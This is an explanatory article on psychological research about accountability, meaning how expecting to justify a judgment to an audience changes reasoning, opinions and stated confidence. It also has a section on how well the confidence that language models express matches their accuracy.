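# How an Expected Audience Changes the Certainty That People and Language Models Express

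## Accountability, confidence and three ways an audience can change an answer

People who expect to explain an answer to someone often answer differently, or with more or less certainty, than they would anonymously. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s under the name of accountability. More recently, researchers have found that the certainty a language model expresses can also change with what the user says.

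Suppose a civil servant has to estimate the chance that a new bridge will open on time. On an anonymous form, she writes 80%. On another occasion, she knows she will have to defend her estimate to an engineer who is known for challenging estimates and has not yet said anything about this bridge. She rereads the contractor's reports and writes 65%. Then a friend says over dinner that the bridge is bound to be late and asks what she thinks, and she says maybe fifty-fifty.

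The bridge is the same in all three cases, and the numbers alone do not show why they differ. When she expected the engineer, she may have found a problem she had missed, or she may have begun to see 80% as a risky figure to put her name to. At dinner she may have changed her mind or wanted to avoid an argument. If the friend works for the contractor, his opinion is evidence, and it is reasonable for her to move towards it.

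### Who answers to whom, and from when

Accountability is the expectation of having to explain or justify a judgment to someone. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on the work of intelligence analysts, the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011) break accountability down by asking "who must answer to whom for what", under which ground rules, and with what consequences for falling short. Each of these can vary. For example, the audience may or may not have made its views known, and it may tolerate dissent or punish it. It may judge how the analyst reached a conclusion, or only whether the conclusion proved right.

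Accountability can vary in many ways, and findings about its effects are mixed. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a systematic review of 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016, finds many desirable effects on individual decisions. Tetlock and Mellers list experiments in which accountable people gave better-calibrated probabilities and took contrary evidence more seriously, but also experiments in which they were more likely to stick with failing investments. Philip Tetlock, whose experiments shaped much of this field, said in a 2017 interview with Government Executive that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. In his account, useful accountability requires a respected audience whose views are unknown and no pressure to justify what one has already said or done.

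That last condition is about timing, and writers on accountability often conflate three cases that should be kept separate. In the first, the civil servant hears about the engineer before she opens the contractor's reports, so she can read them with his likely objections in mind. This is predecisional accountability, in which she knows of the audience before weighing the evidence and taking a position. In the second, she hears about him after reading everything but before writing a figure. What she noticed in the reports, and what she skimmed, is now largely settled, but she can still reconsider her conclusion or word it more carefully. In the third, she has already sent her figure of 80% to her whole department when he asks her to defend it. This is post-hoc accountability, the pressure to justify a position already taken, and her easiest course is to look for reasons why 80% was right.

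In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) showed participants some of other people's answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to predict the rest. Some participants learned before seeing this evidence that they would have to justify their predictions, some learned only afterwards, and others remained anonymous. Those warned early made more accurate predictions and reported more appropriate confidence than either of the other groups. If expecting an audience only made people more cautious about the confidence they reported, the late warning should have worked about as well as the early one, since people can write down a lower number without preparation.

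Whether people have committed to a position is separate from when they learn of their audience. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989), some participants differed from the others because they committed themselves by recording their political positions before they wrote out their thoughts. They already knew of their audience when they recorded those positions, so they do not count as "told afterwards".

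### What a lower number can mean

Confidence is well calibrated when it matches the share of answers that prove right. Suppose the civil servant makes ten predictions, gives each a 90% chance, and gets seven right. Her average confidence is 90%, her accuracy is 70%, and the difference, 20 points, is her overconfidence. Had she given the same ten predictions a 70% chance each, she would have been calibrated. (Ten is far too few for a real test. Someone whose 90% really does mean 90% will still get seven or fewer right out of ten about 7% of the time.)

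Because overconfidence is an average, errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, someone might state 90% confidence in half of their answers and 50% in the other half, but be right 70% of the time in each half. Their overconfidence is zero, even though their confidence is off by 20 points in both halves. Researchers therefore often report expected calibration error too. They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, take the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. In this example, the expected calibration error is 20 points.

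Suppose the civil servant stops being overconfident when she expects the engineer as her audience. She could do this through caution alone, by taking 20 points off every prediction. She would still have seven right out of ten, and her confidence figures would not help a reader tell the good predictions from the bad. Alternatively, she could think harder, correct one mistake and notice which questions are really uncertain. She might then give five predictions 100% and get all five right, and give the other five 60% and get three right. That makes eight correct, with an average confidence of 80%. Both routes reduce her overconfidence and calibration error to zero, but only the second gives a reader more correct predictions and helps identify the most reliable ones. Caution alone also ignores the evidence. If nine of the original ten predictions had been right, the same 20-point cut would have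 left her 20 points underconfident.

Tetlock and Mellers make a similar point about yes-or-no judgments. They imagine three analysts who are equally good at telling countries that are building nuclear weapons from countries that are not. The first raises the alarm on slight evidence and so gives more false alarms, the second demands a great deal of evidence and so misses more weapons programmes, and the third falls in between. If pressure from above only changes how much evidence an analyst requires, it reduces one kind of error and increases the other. To make fewer errors overall, the analyst has to process information differently or get better information.

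A study of clinical prediction by Ruscio (2000) may show something like the cautious route. Among 112 participants, accountability improved performance on confidence under some task conditions but was unrelated to accuracy. People can evidently express more appropriate confidence without making better predictions.

### Reasoning, private confidence and the statement

Tetlock and Mellers distinguish what analysts say they think from how they actually think. For questions about certainty, it also helps to separate reasoning from confidence, because the civil servant could reason as before and still feel less sure out of nerves about the engineer. An audience can change her reasoning, meaning the evidence she takes in and what she makes of it. It can change her private confidence, meaning how sure she is when nobody will see the answer. Or it can change only her statement. A change in her reasoning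 will usually change her confidence and her statement too.

Each kind of change requires different evidence. A change in reasoning should affect more than the confidence rating. It might produce more accurate answers, better memory for the evidence, different considerations in a written list of thoughts, or judgments that respond differently to different kinds of information. The obvious way to measure private confidence is to ask twice, once on a form that the audience will never see and once in front of the audience. A gap between the two answers suggests that the audience changed what the person stated. The method is imperfect because whoever collects the confidential form is also an audience of a sort, and someone who has just said "90%" aloud may write the same number in private to be consistent.

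Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, designed an experiment to separate changed reasoning from a cautious statement. They asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student called Robert, and told them to answer 3.0, roughly the university average, if they felt they had nothing useful to go on. Before reading anything, half were told that they would discuss their impressions in a tape-recorded interview. The other half were assured that not even the experimenter would know how they had answered. Some participants learned only that Robert studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also read irrelevant facts, such as that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. A third group got additional good reasons for the same conclusion, such as that he found most of his courses boring or interesting, and a last group got reasons that pointed the opposite way.

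If accountability merely makes people wary of sticking their necks out, accountable participants should stay closer to 3.0 whatever they read. They did not.

| What participants read | Average distance from 3.0, accountable | Average distance from 3.0, anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Hours plus irrelevant facts | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Hours plus further good reasons | 0.78 | 0.67 |
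| Hours plus contrary reasons | 0.08 | 0.18 |

Accountable participants made more extreme judgments than anonymous ones when the evidence all pointed one way, and more moderate judgments when it was mixed or included irrelevant facts. A second scenario, about a therapy patient, gave much the same pattern. This is hard to explain unless accountability changed how people handled the information. It doesn't show that accountable participants reasoned better, though, because the irrelevant facts should have made no difference and yet influenced them more. One of them took Robert's cheerfulness as a sign that he was superficial and so would have poor grades.

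Accountable participants rated their confidence at 4.39 on average, against 4.71 for anonymous ones, and Tetlock and Boettger found no sign that the drop depended on what people had read. Caution would produce a uniform drop, but so would thinking of more objections or feeling nervous. Because nobody gave a second, confidential rating, the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also cannot show whether the lower confidence was better calibrated, because Robert was only a written description and had no real grades. The study therefore provides good evidence that the audience changed the reasoning behind the predictions, but much weaker evidence about why people said they were less sure.

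### Signs of certainty in a language model

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. This gives researchers a measure that psychologists don't have for human participants. If the model has to choose between options A, B, C and D, a researcher can read the probability of each letter and rescale the four so that they add up to one. For example, if the raw values are 0.60, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.02, the rescaled probability of option A is 75%.

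The model's output can also include an explicit statement of confidence, in numbers or words, called verbalised confidence. It can include a hedge, such as "possibly", that weakens a claim. A researcher can also ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answer is the same. If 14 of 20 runs give the same answer, the agreement rate is 70%.

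Token probability is a questionable stand-in for the private confidence behind a model's stated number. The model computes token probabilities from all the preceding text, which already includes whatever the user has said about themselves and their opinions. That text also includes the model's own earlier words, which caused a problem for Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Once a model has written out its reasoning and concluded that the answer should be C, the letter C becomes very probable whether or not the reasoning was good. In the three models where they could compare the two measures, token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence and, in most cases, slightly worse calibrated.

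They mainly wanted to know how well stated confidence matches accuracy. In a preregistered study, meaning they had fixed the analysis plan in advance, they gave 11 models six sets of questions and told each model to give an honest probability that its answer was correct. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 percentage points. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the exact figures are best treated as a baseline.

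Results also vary widely around the average. On reading-comprehension questions, OpenAI's o3 was right 98% of the time and stated 76% confidence. On logic puzzles from a law-school admission test, GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, was right 36% of the time and stated 86% confidence. Psychologists have long known that people are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Part of the effect is close to arithmetic, because confidence that tracks accuracy only loosely will not fall as far as accuracy does when the questions get harder. A figure like 9 points therefore depends on the mix of questions, so an experiment on audiences has to ask a model the same questions under each condition.

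To vary only the difficulty, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess the age at which an American of a given sex and current age would die, and to say how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the real probability. For the 1-year margin, the models stated 34% on average, when the real figure was under 10%. For the 20-year margin, they stated 81%, when the real figure was 92%. Stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the real probability for models built to reason at length before answering, and 0.48 for ordinary chat models. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 3 did worst. Its stated confidence hardly changed with difficulty, so its overconfidence rose almost one for one as the questions got harder. Some of the best performers had an advantage, since about 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly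 drew on specific values from the life tables. The hard-easy effect remained when Michael and colleagues kept only answers with no sign of such knowledge.

Michael and colleagues excluded 54 hedged answers, such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring them. They also ran every model except o3 without randomness in the choice of tokens, so their results cannot show whether a model that states 90% confidence would give the same answer nine times out of ten.

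## Explaining political opinions to a liberal, a conservative or a stranger

In the bridge example, the friend at dinner had shared an opinion but the engineer had not. In their 1989 experiment, Tetlock and colleagues used political opinions to test how much knowing the audience's opinion matters, and whether it still matters once people have written down their own.

Tetlock and colleagues assumed that people want the approval of whoever they answer to and would rather not think harder than they have to. Someone who knows the audience's opinion and has not yet taken a position can win approval with little effort by moving towards that opinion, which psychologists call a strategic attitude shift. Someone who does not know the audience's opinion cannot do this, and so has more reason for pre-emptive self-criticism, which means thinking of objections the audience might raise and doing so before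 taking a position. Once people have committed themselves, a change of mind could make them look weak, so Tetlock and colleagues expected them to turn to defensive bolstering, or collecting reasons for the position they had already taken. People can also combine these responses. Someone facing a stranger might guess the stranger's politics, lean that way and prepare for objections as well.

### Eight groups of students

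Tetlock and colleagues asked 325 students about four policies: affirmative action quotas, the death penalty, a freeze on new American and Soviet nuclear weapons, and tuition at the University of California, which then charged fees for services but not for teaching.

They assigned the students at random to eight groups of about 40. Two groups were anonymous, and the experimenter promised them that nobody could trace their answers and that researchers at another institution would analyse them. Students in the other six groups expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Two of these groups knew nothing about their partner's politics. Two expected a liberal who favoured affirmative action and the freeze and opposed the death penalty and tuition, and the last two expected a conservative with the opposite views.

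In each pair of groups, one group wrote down their thoughts on each issue for five minutes and then rated the policies on 7-point scales, such as unfair to fair and foolish to wise. The other group gave their ratings first. The students who expected a conversation knew that their partner would see their ratings, but they had been promised that their written thoughts would stay confidential. The thoughts were therefore closer to private reasoning than the ratings were, although students may have used them to rehearse defending their opinions.

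### Scoring the thoughts

Two coders scored each list of thoughts for integrative complexity, on a scale from 1 to 7. The score depends on how many sides of an issue the text recognises and how far it connects them. On the death penalty, for example, students wrote things like this:

- **Score 1:** Executions are barbaric, a civilised society never kills in revenge, and it is hard to see why anyone disagrees.
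- **Score 3:** Some crimes are so horrible that death seems the only fitting punishment, but courts make mistakes and might execute an innocent person.
- **Score 5:** People's views depend on whether they think about the victims or the offenders. After weighing both, the writer accepts the death penalty only for exceptionally cruel crimes and only when guilt is certain.

The even numbers mark transitions between these levels. A score of 7 requires a grasp of complicated trade-offs, and no student reached it. Liberals and conservatives can earn the same scores, because the coders score an argument's structure and ignore its conclusion. The two coders agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.87. Where they disagreed, Tetlock and colleagues used the score from the coder who did not know the hypotheses or which group a text came from.

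Complexity is different from uncertainty. The writer of the third example could be completely sure of that rule, while someone who writes only "I suppose it's probably wrong" sounds unsure but would score 1 for complexity. The two overlap in wording, though. In his Government Executive interview, Beck's *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (2017), Tetlock says that presidents' speeches count as more complex when they are full of words like "however", "although" and "but". A speaker can add such words for appearances, which is a good reason to score thoughts that the audience will not see.

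The table gives the average complexity of the thoughts and the average rating of the policies. Ratings run from 1 to 7, and higher numbers are more liberal.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first | Rating, thoughts first | Rating, ratings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
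| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

### Thinking before taking a position

Among students who wrote their thoughts first, those who expected a stranger scored 0.49 points higher on complexity than those who expected nobody. All the averages are low. If every list had scored either 1 or 3, students would have recognised two sides in 28% of the anonymous lists and about 53% of the lists from those expecting a stranger. The difference was statistically significant on three of the four issues and went in the same direction on the fourth, tuition.

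Tetlock and colleagues had worried that students explaining their opinions to a stranger might move to the middle of the scale to avoid disagreeing sharply with anyone. The students did recognise more sides of the issues, but their opinions stayed much the same, with the average rating moving only from 4.80 to 4.68.

Students who expected a liberal partner rated the policies 0.69 points more liberally than the anonymous students did, and those who expected a conservative rated them 0.43 points more conservatively. Both groups' complexity scores were only slightly above the anonymous students' score and well below those of students who expected a stranger.

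However, people who knew their audience's opinion did not always keep to one side of the question. On average, 82% of an anonymous student's thoughts on an issue supported whichever side, liberal or conservative, the student had more thoughts for. The figure was also 82% for students expecting a liberal, but 75% for those expecting a stranger and 74% for those expecting a conservative. Most of these students were liberals, who listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones overall. Apparently, most of them thought of the other side's arguments when they expected a conservative but had little reason to when they expected a liberal.

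Tetlock had found in an earlier experiment that people who resist shifting their views towards those of a known audience think in more complex ways than people who shift. In the 1989 study, students who took more conservative positions in front of a liberal did have more complex thoughts than those who took liberal ones, but students who took liberal positions in front of a conservative showed no such difference. Tetlock and colleagues attributed this to the mood on campus, where a liberal opinion may have seemed to need less defence.

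Students shifted their ratings towards their partner's views only if they had first spent time writing out their thoughts. Those who gave their ratings first did not shift reliably towards either partner, even though they knew just as much about the partner's politics. Tetlock and colleagues had expected students to shift with or without time to think, because agreeing with the audience is supposed to take little effort.

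This counts against the idea that people agree with an audience by reflex. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that students had tried to see the issues as their partner would and had adopted some of that perspective. As evidence, they found that the shift became smaller, but did not disappear, when they adjusted statistically for how many liberal and conservative thoughts each student had listed. The adjustment cannot show whether the thoughts or the shift came first, because a student who had already decided to be agreeable may have listed agreeable thoughts in preparation.

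The 1989 experiment leaves open whether students changed their opinions or only agreed with their partner temporarily. A second, private rating after the conversation would have helped to settle this, but Tetlock and colleagues did not ask for one. Tetlock told Beck about what he calls elastic-band shifts, in which people move towards an audience's views and return to their old opinion once the audience has gone.

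### Thinking after taking a position

For students who gave their ratings first, the effect of an audience on complexity reversed. Those who expected a stranger scored 0.25 points lower than anonymous students who also rated first. The drop was 0.32 points for a liberal partner and 0.17 for a conservative one. Tetlock and colleagues report the last drop as just significant (p = .05), but their test statistic, F = 2.70, corresponds to about .10 on the usual two-sided test. If the conservative partner made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in about one experiment in ten. The evidence for the other two drops is much stronger.

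The order of the tasks cannot explain the drops by itself, since anonymous students scored about the same in either order (1.56 and 1.64). This was also surprising. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs and actions conflict, so committing to a position should be enough to make them play down the arguments against it. Judging by the complexity scores, commitment had this effect only when students also expected to defend themselves to someone.

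The thoughts that students listed suggest that commitment had some effect on its own. Anonymous students who had already given their ratings listed an average of 2.26 liberal thoughts per issue, compared with 1.75 for those who had not, while the number of conservative thoughts barely changed. In a mostly liberal group, this looks like people finding more reasons for what they had just said. A person can add another argument for the same side without changing their complexity score. Across all the groups, thoughts also matched ratings more closely when the ratings came first, with correlations of about 0.75 instead of 0.6.

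Expecting the same stranger was associated with more complex thoughts before students took a position and simpler ones after. Nerves about being recorded cannot explain this reversal, because all the accountable students expected to be tape-recorded. This is fairly good evidence that the audience changed the students' reasoning, assuming their confidential notes reflect that reasoning.

### Confidence and timing

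Tetlock and colleagues did not ask the students how sure they were, so the study does not show whether self-criticism lowered their confidence or bolstering raised it. People who look for objections to their views and find answers to them may end up more sure than before. The students' confidence also could not have been checked for calibration, because opinions on the death penalty cannot be scored as right or wrong.

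Mood makes the effect on certainty even harder to guess. On a 7-point scale, accountable students rated their nervousness at 4.30 on average, against 3.11 for anonymous students. They also reported feeling more uncomfortable and having more fun. They were more nervous whatever their partner's politics and whichever task came first. If nervousness makes people say they are less sure, an audience could lower expressed certainty in every group, including the groups that focused on justifying their views. Tetlock and Kim did ask participants how confident they were, in an experiment where predictions could be checked.

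The experiment also did not test post-hoc accountability in its usual sense, because even the students who gave their ratings first already knew of their audience. A test would need students who give their ratings anonymously and only then hear about the conversation. These students might bolster more, because they had no chance to choose a position they could easily defend, or less, if they could revise a rating that the audience had not yet seen.

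### Other experiments with an unknown audience

Tetlock had reported part of the pattern six years earlier, in *Accountability and Complexity of Thought* (1983). According to Sluga's dissertation on accountability, *Hour of Judgment*, participants in that experiment also took positions on controversial social issues. Their positions leaned towards the audience's views when they knew them, and their private thoughts were more complex when they did not. The 1989 experiment repeated this finding and added the effect of commitment, but Tetlock led both experiments.

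In a second paper from 1983, *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions*, Tetlock gave 72 participants evidence about a murder suspect in different orders. People often give too much weight to whatever they read first. Participants who knew before reading the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict did this less, but telling participants afterwards did not reduce the effect. This supports the idea that an audience can change how people take in evidence, and the result does not depend on anyone judging whether a text is complex.

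In *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, Thomas Schillemans adapted the murder case for Dutch professionals. Participants judged the chief executive of a bankrupt semi-public organisation instead of a murder suspect. They read 18 pieces of information without taking notes or turning back. Half of the pieces suggested mismanagement. Participants then estimated the likelihood of mismanagement from 0 to 100 and justified their estimate from memory.

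Schillemans first tested 86 students and 77 regulators. Some of them read, among other information, that someone would assess their judgments, but this had no effect on the results. When he talked to participants afterwards, he found that some had missed or disregarded the notice. He then tried a stronger version with 85 judges and other legal professionals, in which the accountable participants expected to account for their judgment face to face to their peers and professors. They remembered more of the evidence correctly and made fewer mistakes about it than the other participants.

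The failure of the first version is weak evidence about accountability itself, because people cannot prepare for an audience they have not noticed. But Schillemans changed both the warning and the type of participant between the second and third samples, so the stronger warning may not be the whole explanation. A group of 85 is also fairly small, and he did not calculate in advance how many people he needed.

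In the third sample, Schillemans recorded whether people combined the arguments into a reasoned account or left them as a list of bullet points. Accountability made no significant difference, which is the sample's most relevant result for the 1989 pattern. This measure is much cruder than a 7-point complexity score, because a list of bullet points can cover both sides of a case. Still, the professionals remembered more, with no sign that they connected what they remembered any better.

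### Known audiences and failing investments

People also seem to lean towards a known audience outside politics. Tetlock and colleagues cite research on negotiators, who find it harder to reach a compromise when they expect to justify the deal to the people they represent. This is probably because those people want to see toughness. Sluga gives the example of managers, who often rate their employees too generously when they have to answer to them. These cases show changes in what people say or do, but not necessarily in what they think. A manager who writes "excellent" may still privately think "adequate", and unlike the students, the manager has to keep working with the audience.

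*The Trapped Administrator* (Fox and Staw, 1979) is an early and much-cited experiment on bolstering. In a business simulation, people put the most additional money into a failing policy when their job was insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. This evidence is different from a list of thoughts, and in some ways more worrying, because the participants backed up their earlier decision with money.

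In a 1992 experiment on failing investments, Simonson and Staw reported that the effect of accountability depends on whether people have to justify how they decided or how the decision turned out. *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat that experiment, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021), as failed. They stayed as close as they could to the original materials and procedure, and when the effects did not appear, they ran a second experiment with a stronger form of accountability. The failure does not directly contradict Fox and Staw or the 1989 experiment, which used different tasks, but it makes research on failing investments weaker support for defensive bolstering than it once seemed.

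### What the reviews add

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and narrowed the conditions under which an audience makes people think more self-critically. People need to hear about the audience in advance without knowing its views, and they also need to believe that it is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. If they think an audience has no right to influence them, they may defend their opinions even more vigorously or stop making an effort.

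These conditions fit the mixed results well, but they also make the theory harder to refute. Lerner and Tetlock drew the list from many experiments that each varied one or two conditions. For instance, the 1989 experimenters varied the partner's politics and the order of the tasks, but told students nothing about how well informed the partner was. When an unknown audience doesn't make people more self-critical, a defender of the theory can usually find a condition on the list that the experiment didn't quite meet. Sluga notes that many researchers have since tried to use this form of accountability to reduce particular biases, such as people's inflated views of themselves, and that most report improvements.

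*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, the review of 266 experiments, has the largest count of results but is less useful for judging how strong the effects are. In its supplement, Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) explain that they scored each test of an effect as 1 if it was positive, -1 if it was negative and 0 if there was no effect, and then averaged the scores. Two positive results and one null result come to 0.67. Each test counts equally, regardless of how many people took part or how large the effect was. If "no effect" means that a result was not statistically significant, as it usually does, a real effect could also get a low score because many of the experiments on it were too small to detect it reliably.

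The 266 experiments in the review include the 1989 experiment and those in both of Tetlock's 1983 papers, so the review is not an independent check on the 1989 experiment either. Aleksovska and colleagues searched mainly for published work, where null results are often under-represented. According to Schillemans, who draws on the review, 83% of the experiments were run in a laboratory and 73% used students, and accountability had consistently larger effects on students than on professionals. A civil servant's reaction to the engineer will therefore probably be weaker than the 1989 figures suggest.

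Professionals also often answer to several people who want different things. Aleksovska and Schillemans (2022), in *Dissecting multiple accountabilities*, asked 270 Dutch regulators to respond to realistic scenarios of this kind. Having more audiences affected how likely the regulators were to seek help and to put off the decision, and conflict between the audiences' demands had a stronger effect. A student who had to face both the liberal and the conservative might well have wanted to put off answering, but the 1989 experiment didn't allow it.

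## Predicting how other people will behave when a justification is due

Two years before the experiment on political opinions, Tetlock and Kim used a task with checkable answers. Participants predicted how real people had filled in a personality questionnaire and said how confident they were.

People tend to be overconfident when they predict behaviour. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Lee Ross and colleagues collected more than 10,000 predictions people made about their own or someone else's behaviour, and found overconfidence of roughly 10 to 15 percent.

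### Sixteen answers and sixteen predictions

Tetlock and Kim's participants read test-takers' answers to 16 items from Jackson's Personality Research Form and predicted how the same people had answered another 16. The early group, who knew before reading that they would have to justify their responses, made more accurate predictions and had more appropriate confidence in them than the late group and the anonymous group. Their impressions of the test-takers were also more integratively complex than those of the other two groups. The abstract gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so they cannot be compared with Ross's 10 to 15 percent.

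A warning that they will have to explain their predictions in an interview affects readers if it comes before the evidence but not after, perhaps because it changes what they notice. If a test-taker's first few answers suggest shyness, a reader who expects no interview may settle on "shy" and skim the rest. A reader who expects one is more likely to notice that he also enjoys giving speeches, and to conclude that he is reserved at parties but comfortable in a formal role. The two readers will then predict different answers to a later item about whether he would like to chair a committee. Telling the first reader about the interview at this point may make her think harder, but she will remember little about him except that he seemed shy.

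On this account, a late warning should do less harm when people can go back to the evidence. The civil servant who hears about the engineer after reading the contractor's reports can reread them, if she has time and thinks to.

Caution alone probably doesn't explain why the early group's predictions were more accurate than the late group's. Lower confidence ratings could not have made predictions more accurate, but a cautious way of guessing could have. Someone who is unsure can predict whatever most people would answer. If 80% of people agree with a statement, that guess is right 80% of the time and is easy to defend in an interview. But the late group had the same reason to guess this way, because they had not yet made their predictions when they learned of the interview.

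Tetlock and Boettger, who describe this experiment in their own paper, add that complexity of thought mediated the improvement in both accuracy and confidence. This means that people with more complex impressions tended to do better, which statistically accounted for at least some of the early group's advantage. The result fits the explanation about noticing the speeches but does not prove it. Tetlock and Kim could assign people to an audience but not to a level of complexity, so effort alone might have produced both the complex impressions and the good predictions.

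The accuracy result is good evidence that the early warning changed people's reasoning. Its effect on their private confidence is less clear. People who notice more contradictions will probably feel less sure, but the early group also knew they would have to justify their responses, so some may have lowered their ratings a little further for the interviewer's benefit.

Accuracy and confidence do not always improve together. In the clinical experiment by Ruscio, accountability improved confidence under some conditions but had no relation to accuracy. Accuracy was instead associated with need for cognition, which is roughly how much someone enjoys thinking hard. Performance also differed markedly with the amount of clinical information available. The two studies may differ because an audience can more easily push people who do not usually enjoy hard thinking to admit doubt than to find the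 right answer, but this is a guess.

### When a closer look finds too much

By the late 1980s, Tetlock had found several ways in which accountability improved people's judgment. It made them less attached to their first impressions of a murder case and less overconfident about strangers. It also reduced the overattribution effect, in which readers assume that a writer believes what an essay argues and overlook the circumstances in which it was written. Tetlock and Boettger pointed out that complex thinking was likely to help with all these tasks, and they looked for one in which it would make judgment worse.

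The dilution effect is the tendency of irrelevant information to weaken the predictions that people draw from relevant information. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley demonstrated it in 1981. People who knew only that a student studied 3 or 31 hours a week made confident guesses about his grades, but they guessed closer to the average if they also learned something useless, such as how many plants he kept. The usual explanation was that people judge by resemblance. A student who studies three hours a week closely resembles their picture of someone with poor grades, and learning that he also keeps plants and tells jokes weakens the resemblance, although neither fact has any bearing on his grades.

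To choose irrelevant facts for the experiment about Robert's grades, Tetlock and Boettger had 45 students rate how useful 50 possible facts were for predicting grades. They chose from the facts that at least 80% considered worthless for this. Another 15 students confirmed that the chosen facts were still worthless when presented together. In a third group of 40, more than 80% rated each fact as worthless rather than as a sign of an average student. If most had seen the facts as signs of an average student, it would have been sensible to predict grades closer to the average.

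The irrelevant facts cut the average distance between the predicted grade and 3.0 by 45% among anonymous participants and by 82% among accountable ones. In the accountable groups, the predicted grade for a hardworking Robert fell from about 3.6 to 3.1 when the description added that he played tennis and was cheerful. People with nothing useful to go on predicted 3.0, so predicting 3.1 was close to answering "I don't know".

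In the second scenario, participants estimated how likely a therapy patient called David was to be a child abuser, on an 11-point scale with 6 as the average. The relevant facts were more dramatic this time, such as violent sexual fantasies combined with a serious drinking problem, and the irrelevant ones included an IQ of 110 and a back injury from skiing. When participants read the irrelevant facts, their average distance from the midpoint fell from 2.35 to 1.45 if they were anonymous and from 2.55 to 0.45 if they were accountable. But as with Robert, accountable participants went further from the midpoint than anonymous ones (3.65 against 2.65) when all the additional facts supported the same conclusion.

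### Why a moderate prediction can be a bad one

Moderation is often a virtue in a forecaster. To see when it isn't, imagine 200 students, half with above-average grades and half with below-average grades. Forty of the above-average students and 10 of the below-average students study more than 30 hours a week. If all you know about Robert is that he studies that much, he is one of these 50 students, and the chance that his grades are above average is 40 out of 50, or 80%.

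Now you learn that Robert plays tennis, as do 30% of the students in each group, however much they study. Of the hardworking students, 12 of the 40 with good grades and 3 of the 10 with poor grades play tennis. The chance that Robert has good grades is therefore 12 out of 15, which is still 80%. Playing tennis has a likelihood ratio of 1 because it is equally common among students with good and poor grades, so it leaves the odds at 4 to 1.

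Someone might instead treat the tennis as separate evidence that points neither way, assign it 50%, and average that with the 80% to get 65%. If she does this for every hardworking tennis player, she will be underconfident by 15 points. By averaging, she discards information she had, although her figure looks modest and would be easy to defend in an interview.

The same 65% would be an improvement if she had overrated studying to begin with. Suppose that only 30 of the 50 hardworking students have good grades, instead of 40. The right figure is then 60%, and the detail about tennis has happened to reduce her error from 20 points to 5. Tetlock and Boettger's participants may have been in this position, because the pretests measured what students believed about the facts, not how well study hours predict grades at Berkeley. The dilution effect is still a reasoning error, because an irrelevant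 fact should not change an answer, however accurate the answer was. By this standard, the accountable participants did worse than the anonymous ones.

### More thought, but no better aimed

Tetlock and Boettger also scored participants' written impressions for integrative complexity. These are the averages for Robert:

| What participants read | Complexity, accountable | Complexity, anonymous |
|---|---|---|
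| Study hours only | 1.35 | 1.40 |
| Hours plus irrelevant facts | 2.10 | 1.50 |
| Hours plus further good reasons | 2.05 | 1.45 |
| Hours plus contrary reasons | 2.25 | 1.70 |

When participants had only the study hours to consider, an audience made no difference, presumably because there was so little to think about. When they had more information, an audience raised complexity by about 0.6 points, as much for tennis and cheerfulness as for facts with a real bearing on grades. Accountable participants thought harder but did not get better at choosing which facts to think about. One decided that Robert must be emotionally unstable, and so a poor student, because he had never dated anyone for more than two months. Another inferred from his occasional sport that he had plenty of energy, and took this as a good sign.

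Differences between individuals are consistent with the same explanation. Among people who had read irrelevant facts about Robert, those with more complex impressions of him made more moderate predictions (a correlation of -0.46). Among people who had read further good reasons, more complex impressions went with slightly more extreme predictions (0.25). The second correlation could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two is too large for that. But complexity explains only part of the audience's effect. Among those who read irrelevant facts, the correlation between having an audience and making an extreme prediction was -0.36, and it shrank to -0.21 when Tetlock and Boettger adjusted for complexity. They describe the support for their explanation as moderate at most.

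The same habit that made Tetlock and Kim's participants less overconfident led these participants to show what Tetlock and Boettger called "a form of underconfidence". The likeliest reason is that the two experiments used different material. In the earlier one, the evidence and the predictions came from the same personality test, so a reader who searched the 16 answers for patterns had a fair chance of finding real ones. Any pattern a reader found in Robert's tennis was imaginary.

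People's confidence ratings also depended on what they had read. Averaged across accountable and anonymous participants, confidence in the prediction about Robert was 3.99 among those who had read irrelevant or contrary facts and 5.13 among the rest. That 1.14-point gap is more than three times the gap between accountable and anonymous participants. The audience lowered confidence about David by about as much as it did for Robert, from 4.71 to 4.42, although the statistical evidence for that drop is borderline. An audience seems to lower people's stated confidence a little, but in this experiment the contents of the file mattered much more.

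### Was it reasonable to use everything?

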